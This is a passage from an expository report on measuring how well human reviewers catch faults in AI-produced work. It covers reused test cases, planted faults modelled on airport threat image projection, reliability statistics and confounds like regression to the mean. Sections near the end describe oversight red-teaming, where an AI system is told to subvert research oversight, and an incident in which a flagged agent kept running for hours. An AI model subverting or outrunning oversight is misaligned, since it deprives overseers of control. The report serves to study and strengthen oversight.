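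A bank can therefore be much smaller in practice than its total number of questions suggests. In *S2A3*, Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026) measure this with an *effective bank size*, the number of equally used questions that would give the same variety. They simulated 100,000 sessions of two vocabulary tasks from the Duolingo English Test, which selects questions to suit each person's ability. Even with controls on how often each question appeared, the effective size was about 300 out of a possible 595.

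### What studies of repeated exams found

Licensing boards have good data on reuse because people who fail an exam often see some of its questions again when they retake it. Several studies found that seeing questions again helped little. *The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items* (2015) followed 988 people who took the US family medicine exam twice in one year. They took two versions in random order, with 99 questions in common. On the second attempt, their estimated ability rose by 0.187 logits overall. It was only 0.029 logits higher on the repeated questions than on the new ones, a difference of less than one percentage point in the chance of a correct answer. *Repeat testing effects on credentialing exams* (2015) found that people who retook an identical version gained no more than people who took a different one.

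Longer tasks might be easier to remember. Tang and Schultz (2020), in *The Effect of Repeat Exposure to Simulation Based Items*, studied an accountancy licensing exam with simulated work tasks that can take 20 minutes each, so they resemble a code review more than multiple-choice questions do. Among 16,133 candidates who saw at least one task again, estimated ability rose by 0.25 to 0.48 on reused tasks, depending on the time between attempts, and by 0.20 to 0.39 on new ones.

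Tang and Schultz attribute the gains mainly to practice and study, because memory should fade with time, yet the gains on reused tasks grew. But the extra gain on reused tasks also grew, from about 0.05 to 0.09, which would make sense if some candidates remembered a task and used the additional months to look up the answer.

Other studies found clearer effects of reuse. Zhou and Cao (2020) reported in *Does Retest Effect Impact Test Performance of Repeaters in Different Subgroups?* that people who took the same version of a licensing test twice tended to gain more than those who switched versions. Joncas, St-Onge and colleagues (2018) found in *Re-using questions in classroom-based assessment* that a Canadian medical school's unpublished questions became easier each time the school reused them.

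The licensing results probably understate the risk for a team of reviewers. Their candidates faced long exams, and few would have known the other people taking them. A team of 30 that judges the same 40 cases and then goes back to the same office has far more opportunity to remember the cases and discuss them. A small average gain can also hide large gains by a few people. According to the family medicine study, a few candidates might be memorising questions and researching them before the retest, which would barely change the average of 988 people.

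### Detecting leaked cases

The obvious check is whether success on a case rises each time it returns. Brown (2008), in *Consistency of Common Item p-Values across Multiple Choice Exam Administrations*, applied it to certification exams. But success also rises if the test-takers are more able, so a better check compares difficulty after equating, which adjusts for ability. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* did this for an exam taken by British physicians and found no significant change in difficulty between first, second and third uses. This is evidence against a leak of particular questions, but the method would miss a general leak that included the anchor questions used for equating, because it would treat the improvement as higher ability.

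A comparison with newcomers gets round this problem. Suppose the team takes a test that mixes old cases with new ones, and some reviewers joined too recently to have met the old ones:

| | Old cases | New cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning reviewers | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| Newcomers | 70% | 64% | 6 points |

Newcomers score about six points higher on the old cases than on the new ones, so the old cases are easier. Returning reviewers score 18 points higher on them, and exposure probably accounts for the other 12. With 20 returning reviewers, ten newcomers and 20 cases of each kind, that estimate has a standard error of about six points. A small team can therefore detect a large exposure effect but not a slight one. If the newcomers have heard about the old cases from colleagues, the comparison will underestimate the effect.

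Fast answers are weaker evidence of recall than they seem. Babcock and Siegel cite an earlier study in which candidates answered faster when they corrected an old mistake, but the average time per question hardly changed in their own data. A better test is to bring back a faulty case with the fault repaired. A reviewer who reads the code should approve it, but one who relies on memory will reject it. If returning reviewers reject repaired cases more often than newcomers do, some of them are recalling their earlier verdicts.

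### Limiting how often cases appear

Enlarging the bank reduces overlap without changing the test. With 400 cases instead of 200, two 20-case tests share one case on average, and after 12 tests a reviewer has seen 46% of the bank instead of 72%. The added cost comes from writing the extra cases and establishing their reference answers. Westacott, Badger and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Item Generation*, cite an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 for a single exam question. At that price, 200 more cases would cost $300,000 to $500,000.

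An organisation can also cap each case's exposure rate. Sharpnack and colleagues give about 20% as a common ceiling for high-stakes tests. A 20-case test needs at least 100 usable cases under a 20% cap and at least 400 under a 5% cap. *Computerized adaptive testing* (2010) describes two ways to limit exposure, one of which is to choose at random from a group of suitable cases. If the test needs one encryption case and five are about equally good, random choice gives each an exposure rate of 20%. The test loses some precision whenever the five aren't equally informative.

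The other way is to give each case its own limit, as the Sympson–Hetter method does. According to *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024), a case the computer selects must pass a random draw before anyone sees it. If the computer would select a case for half of all tests and the cap is 20%, the case should pass the draw 40% of the time. When it fails, the computer picks another case, which then appears more often. Test designers therefore have to adjust the probabilities through repeated simulations. The *Survey* adds that the method may do little to increase the use of rarely used questions.

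These methods suit tests with thousands of candidates. In a team of 30, a 20% cap would still let six people see a case in each round and describe it to the other 24. The team would gain more from a log of who has seen which case and a rule against showing anyone the same case twice within a set number of years.

Retiring cases after one or two uses prevents most of the effect of repeated exposure, but the organisation must keep paying for replacements. *Prompt engineering for single-best-answer multiple-choice questions in licensing examinations* recommends explicit criteria for retiring questions that have drifted or leaked. As with cases that have become harder, the change in difficulty alone isn't a reason to drop a case that has become easier, because reviewers may have learned something.

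Withholding feedback also protects cases, but it makes it harder for reviewers to learn from their mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers promptly which kinds of fault they missed, and to explain individual cases only after retiring them. Publishing retired cases seems fairly safe. *Effects of test item disclosure on medical licensing examination* reports that the average success rate was 75% before Korea began publishing its questions, which it didn't reuse, and 76% afterwards.

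The American Osteopathic Association, by contrast, lets doctors who fail its new longitudinal assessment retake the questions they missed once seven days have passed, with the answers "still fresh in your mind" (*New longitudinal assessment experience goes live January 2026*). That may teach them the material, but it makes the second score a poor measure of how much they had retained.

### Variants of old cases

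Altering an old case usually takes less work than writing a new one. An organisation could rename the variables in a faulty code change, move it to a different product and keep the same fault. But details that look irrelevant may affect how hard a case is. Westacott and colleagues used software to make four variants of each of 50 medical questions, changing details that they expected to make no difference. Each of 2,218 final-year students at 12 UK medical schools took one of the four resulting papers. For 21 of the 46 questions kept after review, the success rate differed by at least 15 percentage points between variants.

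One of these questions described a patient with an inflamed gallbladder. Students did better when the pain was in the textbook location than when it was in the upper middle of the abdomen, where the pain led many of them to suspect the pancreas. Expert panels didn't foresee the size of such effects. For a question about kidney stones, they estimated success rates of 52% to 60% across the variants, but the actual rates ranged from 30% to 60%. Some of the variation may reflect differences between schools, because each school used only one exam paper.

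AI models can produce variants in much greater numbers. In *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026) had a model write new settings for physics problems while program code kept the numbers within fixed limits. They used 20 sets of variants in real exams, and in 75% of the sets, students' answers showed no statistically significant differences in difficulty. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the variants were equally difficult, because each one went to only a small fraction of a class of just over 220. Where variants did differ, likely causes included ambiguous wording and layouts that invited a common reasoning error. Liu and colleagues also had 17 smaller AI models attempt the problems, and found that the models' mistakes could help identify flawed variants before students saw them.

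Entirely new cases written by an AI model may be too easy. Damor, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave 100 dental interns 30 questions written by teachers and 30 unedited questions written by Claude Sonnet 5. Thirteen of the AI's questions were answered correctly by more than 85% of the interns, compared with three of the teachers' questions. The AI's questions were also worse at separating strong interns from weak ones, although expert reviewers couldn't reliably tell which questions the AI had written.

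The quality of AI-written questions varies with the model and how people use it. In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, a model customised with lecture slides and old exams wrote questions with an average success rate of 79%, close to the 81% for questions written by experts, but the comparison covered only 29 questions. AI-written cases should therefore be tested on reviewers, just like any others.

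### Anchors that wear out

An organisation can retire most cases after one use, but it has to reuse its anchors. In the earlier example, the team's success on 20 anchors fell from 70% to 62%. If the reviewers had remembered four of the 20 and got 95% of those right, they would have scored 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 62%, or about 69%, which would have hidden most of the decline. Equating would also have made this year's fresh cases seem harder than they were. If those cases later became anchors, the team would look better than it was.

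It matters which cases each reviewer has seen. *Recent Scaling, Linking, & Equating Related Publications 2010–2022* (2022), from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), summarises a study of a licensing test by Kim and Walker. Equating results for repeaters as a group were almost the same as those for first-time candidates. But when the researchers separated repeaters by the version they had taken before, the subgroups' results differed substantially from those for all candidates.

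A team can reuse cases without showing anyone the same case twice. It divides its reviewers at random into two halves and collects two new sets of 20 cases every year:

| | Half A judges | Half B judges |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Set 1 | Set 2 |
| Year 2 | Sets 2 and 3 | Sets 1 and 4 |
| Year 3 | Sets 4 and 5 | Sets 3 and 6 |

Sets 1 and 2 link the first two years, sets 3 and 4 link the next two, and so on. From the second year on, each half judges both an old set and a new one, so a difference in ability between the halves cancels out of the comparison. For a team of 30, the standard error of each year's change is about 0.12 logits, the same as with 20 ordinary anchors. The design requires 40 new cases a year and depends on the two halves not discussing the cases. Errors still build up over a long chain of links.

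Variants could serve as anchors too, but with less precision. If each variant typically differs in difficulty from its original by half a logit, or about 12 percentage points, the standard error for the same team rises from 0.12 to 0.16 logits.

Resting anchors between uses can help to preserve them for long-term comparisons. Babcock and Siegel also studied 683 people who had passed the imaging exam, given up or lost their certification, and retaken the exam after a median of 9.8 years. Their success rate on repeated questions fell by 7.9 points, whereas it had risen by 5.6 points among people who retook the exam after failing it. Old questions could therefore still reveal a decline after a decade, although any that people remembered would have made the decline look smaller. An organisation that keeps some first-year cases for occasional reuse could rest them for five years at a time and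 never give feedback on them. The study doesn't establish whether five years is long enough, so newcomers should judge the same cases as a check.

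## Planting known faults in everyday work

Reviewers judging cases from a case bank may try harder, and come across far more faults, than they do in everyday work. To measure how well they do on a normal day, an organisation can hide known faults, called *planted cases*, among their ordinary reviews and record which ones they find.

People can perform very differently at work and in a test. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group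 had missed at work.

Part of the explanation is the *target prevalence effect*. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they flag one and stop searching sooner, so they miss a larger share. The radiologists' lower false alarm rate at work (20%, against 27% in the session) fits this pattern. Their d′ was also lower at work (1.37 against 1.79). With only 100 cases, either difference could be due to chance. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, people in laboratory searches also responded faster when targets were rare and missed many of them, but the misses were easy to reduce by letting people correct their answers. Correcting answers helps with hasty responses, but not with faults the reviewer never noticed.

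The session also differed from ordinary work because the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, since people should try harder for patients who seem real. An announced test of people who review AI output usually differs from their ordinary work in both ways, so its hit rate probably overestimates how much they catch on a normal day.

Asking reviewers how well they are doing won't correct the estimate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

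Announced tests can still rank people usefully. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (2018), Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe gave US airport screeners 72 simulated X-ray images on a tablet. Screeners who did better on this test were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint.

### Threat image projection

Airports have planted cases for more than twenty years, using *threat image projection* (TIP). The X-ray system takes a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb and merges it into the scan of a real passenger's bag. The screener sees only the combined image, and presses a button if it seems to contain a prohibited item. A message then shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the system removes it and the screener inspects the real scan again. If there was no projection, staff examine the bag. The system logs each projection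 as a hit or a miss.

European rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

The largest study of whether these scores deserve that weight is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). It covers 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 cabin-baggage screeners at one European airport over four years. The airport projected items into 2.9% of scans, and the screeners knew about this monitoring.

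To estimate reliability, the researchers divided each screener's results at random into two halves, matched by date, and correlated the two hit rates across all screeners. If the scores were mostly luck, someone who did well in one half would do no better than average in the other. But each half contains only half the data, so the correlation understates the reliability of the full score. The *Spearman–Brown formula* corrects for this:

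r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original score and r₂ is the reliability of a score based on k times as many events. The formula works because using k times as many events divides the chance variation by k but leaves the real differences between people unchanged. For example, if two halves correlate at 0.54, the reliability of the whole is 2 × 0.54 / 1.54, or 0.70.

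The formula can also be turned round to find how many events a given reliability requires:

k = r₂(1 − r₁) / (r₁(1 − r₂))

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes k times as many events, where k = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.1), or 3.86. If 100 events give a reliability of 0.7, it takes about 390 to reach 0.9.

The formula assumes that every event measures the same ability, which was not obvious for weapons that appear at random positions in random bags. Buser and colleagues found that its predictions nevertheless matched the observed reliabilities closely. The number of events that a screener needed rose over the four years:

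| Reliability | Events needed, first half-year | Events needed, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

About 100 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. When the hit rate later rose above that level, screeners' scores bunched together near the top. Chance error shrank, but the differences between screeners shrank more, so reliability fell. Buser and colleagues cite 0.7 as the usual minimum for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally 0.9, for decisions about individuals. In the last half-year, no screener saw the 728 projections needed for 0.9.

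The hit rate might have risen because screeners had improved or because they had come to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, which would have left many in use for several years. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

In an earlier study, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) compared the hit rates of 333 cabin baggage screeners on odd and even days. After seven months, the correlation was only 0.33, or 0.50 with the Spearman–Brown correction. Most screeners were catching nearly everything, so their scores hardly differed. But among 74 screeners of checked baggage, who had a harder set of images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. Checked-baggage systems show complete, prepared images of bags, so the weapon in each image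 always sits in the same place among the same objects, which removes much of the random variation in difficulty.

A reliability of 0.7 is little help in judging whether one person's score has changed. Suppose a screener's true hit rate falls from 80% to 70%. With 100 events before and 100 after, the standard error of the difference is about six percentage points, so chance could easily hide the fall. With 390 events in each period, the standard error is about three points.

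### Do the scores predict real detection?

In a *covert test*, someone tries to carry a real prohibited item, such as a knife or a gun, past the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues used about 1,190 such tests to check the validity of the projection scores. (The paper gives the number of tests as 1,184 or 1,194 and the number of screeners as 468 or 474 in different places.) Screeners found the item in 79% of tests. After adjustment for test difficulty, item type, checkpoint and machine, a projection hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 46% higher odds of finding the item. If the average screener passes a test 79% of the time, a screener whose projection hit rate is one standard deviation above average would pass it about 85% of the time, and a screener one standard deviation below average would pass it about 72% of the time.

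According to Buser and colleagues, the Mitroff team had earlier found a correlation of 0.31 between projection scores and covert test results in one data set and none in another, and considered the question open. The new result is stronger, but it rests on an average of more than 1,000 projections per screener, so it doesn't establish that 100 are enough to predict covert test results. The researchers also counted projections from both before each covert test and up to six months after it, so the result shows that the two measures were correlated over the same period, but not that projection scores can forecast covert test results.

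Screeners also found a larger share of the projections than of the real items. A screener who finds 90% of projections may therefore find fewer than 90% of real weapons, although a lower projection score still suggests a weaker screener.

### How long it takes to test an AI reviewer

Suppose an engineer reviews 50 small code changes a day and the organisation plants a fault in 2% of them. The engineer then sees one planted fault a day, so seeing 100 takes 100 working days, or about five months. Seeing 390 would take more than a year and a half, by which time the engineer's ability may have changed. At the same rate, the engineer in the earlier examples, who reviews 1,000 changes a year, would need five years to see 100 planted faults.

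The airport figure of 100 events is also only a rough guide to other work, because reliability depends on how much people differ. If reviewers find 70% of planted faults on average and their true hit rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, it takes about 47 events to reach a reliability of 0.7. If the standard deviation is five points, it takes about 190.

Results for a whole team arrive much faster. Thirty reviewers who each see one planted fault a day produce 600 events in a month of 20 working days. If every fault is different, the standard error of the team's hit rate is about two percentage points. But the team would need about 6,600 faults a year, and someone has to verify each one. An airport can reuse the same thousand images by merging them into different bags, but a software fault has to fit the code around it. Showing each fault to ten reviewers would reduce the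 number to 660, but the reviewers might then tell each other about them.

Some of the most consequential reviewers see very few cases. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that each week AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work, and people read about 50 of them. Planting faults in 2% of those 50 would produce one planted fault a week for the whole group, so reaching 100 would take nearly two years. Such a group would learn more from announced tests.

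If the automated checker marks 90% of faults, as in the first example, only about ten of every 100 planted faults will reach the engineer unmarked. The other 90 mainly test whether the engineer reads the marks. The organisation can run candidate faults through the checker first and plant only those it misses, but this changes how often the engineer meets unmarked faults. In the first example, only two changes in 1,000 contained a fault that the checker missed. Planting 20 more would make such faults about eleven times as common, and the engineer might start to read unmarked code more carefully.

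### How planting distorts the score

Planting faults changes the attention it is supposed to measure. Airports do this deliberately, projecting images of threats partly to make threats less rare and to give screeners feedback, both of which should improve detection. The scores may therefore overstate how well screeners would do without the projections. Evans and colleagues limited this effect by planting cases so slowly that the share of mammograms showing cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%.

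An organisation that compares scores over several years should at least keep the planting rate constant, because raising it from 1% to 4% could raise the hit rate without any change in skill. Comparing hit rates during months with more and fewer planted faults would show roughly how strong this effect is. Reviewers should also know that the organisation plants faults, even if they don't know when. Knowing this may also make them more careful, and Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests plausibly overstate real detection.

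Inserted faults can look out of place, and airports have the same problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projections from their own airport. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 8% of projections into bags but 65% of those onto loose items in trays.

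Reviewers could recognise a planted software fault by its unusual coding style or a missing entry in the change history. Before using a batch, the organisation can show outside engineers a mixture of planted and natural faults and ask which are which. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the planted faults need more work.

Most cabin-baggage systems record no usable false-alarm rate, so a screener who has become more suspicious but no better at spotting threats looks more skilled. In Hofer and Schwaninger's data, individual screeners stopped between 0% and 19% of ordinary bags. But some of the stopped bags held real prohibited items, and Buser and colleagues note that screeners reject many others for breaking the rules on liquids or electronics. Checked-baggage systems avoid the problem by also planting bags known to be harmless.

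Code review offers another solution, because somebody normally follows up each rejection. Over 100 days, the engineer reviews 4,900 ordinary changes as well as the 100 planted ones. Suppose the engineer rejects 300 of the ordinary changes and follow-up confirms faults in 50. The other 250 are false alarms, a rate of about 5%. Some of the changes the engineer approved will also contain faults, but too few to alter that rate much. The false-alarm rate and the hit rate on planted faults give an estimate of d′ for everyday work.

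Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who only ever encounter projections may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no projection. A reviewer who flags a real fault and reads "this was not a planted case" could likewise assume that nothing is wrong. The message should therefore say that the flag has gone to someone for investigation.

Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. A break takes little time, but one miss is weak evidence that someone needs retraining, because a good reviewer who finds 80% of planted faults and sees one a day will still miss about one a week.

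The records must also be complete. If results are missing mostly from busy days or older machines, the average will be wrong however many events it includes. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at US airports, make sure every airport submitted all its projection results to the national database, by hand if automatic uploading was unavailable.

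### Taking the faults out again

Unlike a projected image of a gun, which exists only on a screen, a planted software fault could reach customers. The dangerous faults are the ones the reviewer misses, because the reviewer has approved them. Planted faults therefore have to be removed whether or not the reviewer catches them.

Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms fictitious names and record numbers and blocked them from official interpretation. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. For software, it is safest to plant faults in a copy of the code that nobody can release. If reviewers would notice the copy, the release system needs a list of planted changes and must block them all, whatever the reviewer decides. Someone outside the review team should check each day that the number of faults removed equals the number planted.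 If the organisation made a planted case by altering a genuine change, the original still needs a proper review, preferably by someone who has not seen the altered version.

Work is unsuitable for planted faults if an approval takes effect within seconds or an AI agent acts on it directly. In those cases, the test should run in a simulation. The organisation should also keep verdicts on planted cases out of the data it uses to train the AI system, since an approval of a planted fault would otherwise count as evidence that the faulty work was good.

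### Testing the whole system

Chan and colleagues' list of metrics, introduced earlier, includes two that could easily be mistaken for measures of reviewers. One is a controlled exercise called oversight red-teaming. An organisation instructs an AI system to subvert its research process, inside an isolated environment that resembles the real one, and records the percentage of attempts that its oversight catches. Chan and colleagues count this as a measure of oversight capacity, not oversight achieved, because good results in an exercise don't guarantee the same vigilance in practice. They add that the exercise doesn't measure how often an AI system would attempt subversion without being told to, and that the artificial setting may change how the system behaves.

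The exercise measures the whole system, because monitoring software, access controls and people can all stop an attempt. If the detection rate stays at 90% for three years, the software may have improved while people got worse at catching attempts. To measure how well people detect attempts, the organisation has to record who or what caught each one and include some that reach a reviewer without any automated warning.

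Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar measure for AI companies, the share of deliberately planted flaws that escape both AI monitors and human reviewers. They report that such tests exist for monitors, but that nobody has published a comparable one for human reviewers. They estimate that people at leading companies look at less than 0.01% of AI activity. At that rate, a flaw planted at random would almost never reach a person unless a monitor flagged it first, so the overall score would depend almost entirely on the monitors. They also propose testing people more directly, by counting how often managers reject deliberately flawed proposals for decisions that the company reserves for humans.

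An exercise can also measure how long the response takes. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. A test that scored only detection would have counted this as a success.

Covert tests at airports are system tests too. The TSA's page *Covert Testing* describes their purpose as assessing "system-wide effectiveness", not catching an individual officer. It adds that once officers begin to consistently discover the testers' methods, the testers devise harder ones. Harder tests are sensible for security, but they make the pass rate useless as a record of change, since it could stay flat while officers improve. Poor execution can also make results hard to interpret. GAO observed 26 covert tests, and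 its report *Aviation Security* (2019) recommended that the TSA improve the quality of airports' test results.

### Learning from faults that escaped

The other metric from Chan and colleagues is a retrospective. An organisation randomly samples AI-produced work, such as code changes or data analyses, and tracks which samples turn out to have defects. For each defect, it records the severity, the kind of review the work received, how much AI helped with that review, and whether the defect was found during review, before release or afterwards. Chan and colleagues treat the results as evidence about how much oversight the organisation achieves and how much it needs.

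The number of faults that escape review depends on the AI that produced the work as well as on the reviewers. Suppose reviewers find 16 of 20 faulty changes in the first year, so four escape. Two years later the AI is better and produces only six faulty changes, of which reviewers find three. Escapes have fallen from four to three, but the share found has fallen from 80% to 50%. The organisation therefore needs to count the faults that reviewers caught as well as those that escaped.

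Recent work always looks better than it is, because some of its faults haven't surfaced yet. A fair comparison gives each year's work the same time for faults to appear, for instance by counting only those found within 12 months. Chan and colleagues warn that even then, later checks may miss some defects, and some checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors.

An escaped fault is not necessarily a reviewer's mistake. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis*, a study of Dutch breast screening, examined 1,446 cancers that doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next. A second look at the last mammograms showed that only 345 of the cancers, about 24%, had been visible and should have led to a referral. Most of the others were presumably too small or too well hidden to see, or had grown since.

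Hindsight affects that judgement. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of how many cancers radiologists miss range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person re-reading the old image knows that cancer appeared later. To learn about its reviewers from escaped faults, an organisation should mix the faulty work with sound work and give both to fresh reviewers who don't know the outcome and have only the information available at the time. If most of them find the fault, the original reviewer probably should have found it too.

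## Telling a real loss of skill from noise and other causes

Suppose the engineer's d′ on the annual unaided test falls from 1.65 to 1.15. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, that means finding 31% of faults instead of 50%. Even in a team of 20 whose skill hasn't changed, chance alone would make one or two people's scores fall that much every year.

### How large a change has to be

A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures this engineer's d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. The change between two such tests includes the errors of both, so its standard error is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. Chance is an unlikely explanation once a change reaches about twice its standard error, which here means a fall of about 0.7. For d′ to fall that far, the engineer would have to go from finding half of all faults to finding a quarter.

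Even then, if the engineer's true d′ fell by exactly 0.7, the measured fall would exceed 0.7 only half the time, so the test would often miss the loss. The true fall would have to be about 1.0 for the test to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

The number of cases should also stay the same from year to year. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, found that the average measured d′ for a given true d′ depends on the length of the test. One reason is that a perfect hit rate makes d′ infinite, so analysts have to adjust it, usually by counting half a miss. With that adjustment, a reviewer whose true d′ is 2.5 scores 2.62 on average with 32 cases of each kind and 2.53 with 128. An organisation that lengthened its test from 32 to 128 cases of each kind would therefore see a small decline even if its reviewers' skill had not changed.

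A team's average change can be measured more precisely than one reviewer's. If the errors of 20 reviewers are independent and everyone changes by the same amount, the threshold falls from 0.7 for one reviewer to 0.7 divided by √20, or about 0.16, for the team's average. In practice the team's threshold will be higher than that.

An error in equating a test version affects everyone who takes that version, so it doesn't average out across reviewers. If the standard error of equating is 0.1 in units of d′, the threshold for the team rises to 0.25, and it would not fall below 0.2 even with a thousand reviewers.

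People also change by different amounts. If five reviewers lose 0.8 each and the other 15 lose nothing, the average falls by 0.2, although no reviewer lost that amount. This variation also matters when an organisation wants to draw a conclusion about reviewers in general, such as how a new tool affects them, because another 20 people might have reacted differently. If true changes have a standard deviation of 0.3, allowing for both this variation and the shared error gives a threshold of about 0.28.

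A change below the threshold doesn't prove that skill has held up. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) recommends setting the largest harmless difference in advance, and claiming "no meaningful change" only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin. Suppose the organisation would accept a change of up to 0.2 in either direction. With a threshold of 0.28, the 90% interval extends 0.24 either side of the estimate, so even if the team scored exactly the same as last year, the organisation couldn't rule out a loss of more than 0.2.

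### Regression to the mean

Luck doesn't carry over from one test to the next, so high scorers tend to fall and low scorers tend to rise. If nobody's ability has changed, the expected second score is

team average + reliability × (first score − team average)

Suppose the team averages 1.7 and the reviewers' true abilities have a standard deviation of 0.4. If one test has a standard error of 0.25, its reliability is 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.25²), or 0.72. A reviewer who scores 2.5 this year should expect about 2.28 next year, and one who scores 0.9 should expect about 1.12. If the organisation sends its lowest scorers on a course, they will seem to improve by 0.22 even if the course is useless.

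A comparison group shows how much of an improvement would have happened anyway. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of US veterans' hospitals, 42 of which had been chosen at random to receive an AI polyp detector. At those 42, 55% of the doctors who had been finding adenomas in fewer than 40% of colonoscopies reached 40% or more after the detector arrived. But so did 20% of the doctors who started below 40% at 97 hospitals without it. Much of that 20% is probably regression to the mean rather than general improvement, because the overall detection rate at those 97 hospitals fell slightly, from 51.8% to 51.1%.

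The problem arises whenever an organisation selects people because of an extreme score. The simplest remedy is to select them with one test, give them a second test before any training, and measure change from the second score.

### Multilevel models and control charts

After several annual tests, an organisation can analyse all the answers together in a *multilevel model*. A simple version extends the Rasch model by letting each reviewer's ability change over time:

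log(P / (1 − P)) = starting ability + yearly change × years − case difficulty

The model estimates the team's average yearly change and how much individuals vary around it, then uses both to estimate each reviewer's change. If one reviewer's measured d′ fell by 0.9 while the team's average fell by 0.1, part of the extra 0.8 is probably chance. If true changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 across reviewers and the standard error of the reviewer's measured change is 0.35, the best estimate of that reviewer's loss is about 0.4.

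Trattner proposes a model of this general kind, with separate effects for people and for the items they judge, and warns that collecting more answers can't fully make up for having too few different items. Such models suit teams of 20 or more with at least three rounds of testing, and they still work when some people miss a round. Five reviewers provide too little information to estimate how much individuals vary.

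A *control chart* is better for results that arrive every week or month, such as hit rates on planted faults. The cumulative-sum version is designed to detect small, lasting shifts. Suppose a team normally finds 80% of planted faults, and each month's figure has a standard error of two percentage points. Each month, someone subtracts the hit rate from 79, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. A total above 8 triggers an alarm. If the true hit rate drops to 77%, the total grows by about two points a month, and the alarm comes after about five months. Waiting for a single month below 74% would take about 15 months on average.

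*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) used cumulative sums to track doctors' detection rates at one hospital for three years, in rooms with and without an AI detector. A control chart, such as one of cumulative sums, can show roughly when performance changed, which helps if the date coincides with a new tool or a reorganisation, but it can't establish the cause.

### When different people take the test

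Suppose five of the 20 reviewers, each with a d′ of 2.5, leave the company, and five people with a d′ of 1.5 replace them. The team's average falls by 5 × 1.0 / 20, or 0.25, although nobody has lost any skill. An organisation can separate turnover from individual change with a simple sum:

change in average = share who stayed × their average change + share replaced × (newcomers' average − leavers' average)

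Here that is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1.0), or −0.25. The fall still matters because the team will find fewer faults, but refresher training for the 15 who stayed would be the wrong response. Turnover can also hide a loss. If the five who left had a d′ of 1.0, their replacements had 2.0, and everyone else lost a third of a point, the average would stay the same.

Following only the people who stayed can still mislead, because they may differ from those who left. Competitors may hire the best reviewers, or people who feel themselves slipping may ask for other work. Comparing the two groups' earlier scores gives some indication of whether they differed, but it can't reveal a decline that began after the leavers' last test.

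Selection can be particularly misleading when AI helps people pass the selection test. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 354 people worked on a series of fraction problems. A random group had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems, and everybody did the last three without it. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12, along with a few who failed an attention check. That removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, since the assistant would give the answers to anyone who asked. Weak participants therefore stayed in the AI group, which solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the group working alone.

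In a second experiment with 667 people, the researchers screened everyone on an unaided pretest instead. Exclusion rates were then nearly equal, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, still statistically significant. The second experiment differed in other ways, so selection may not fully explain why the gap shrank. But an organisation that decides which reviewers to keep based on their assisted results would make the same mistake as the first experiment.

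### When people stop trying

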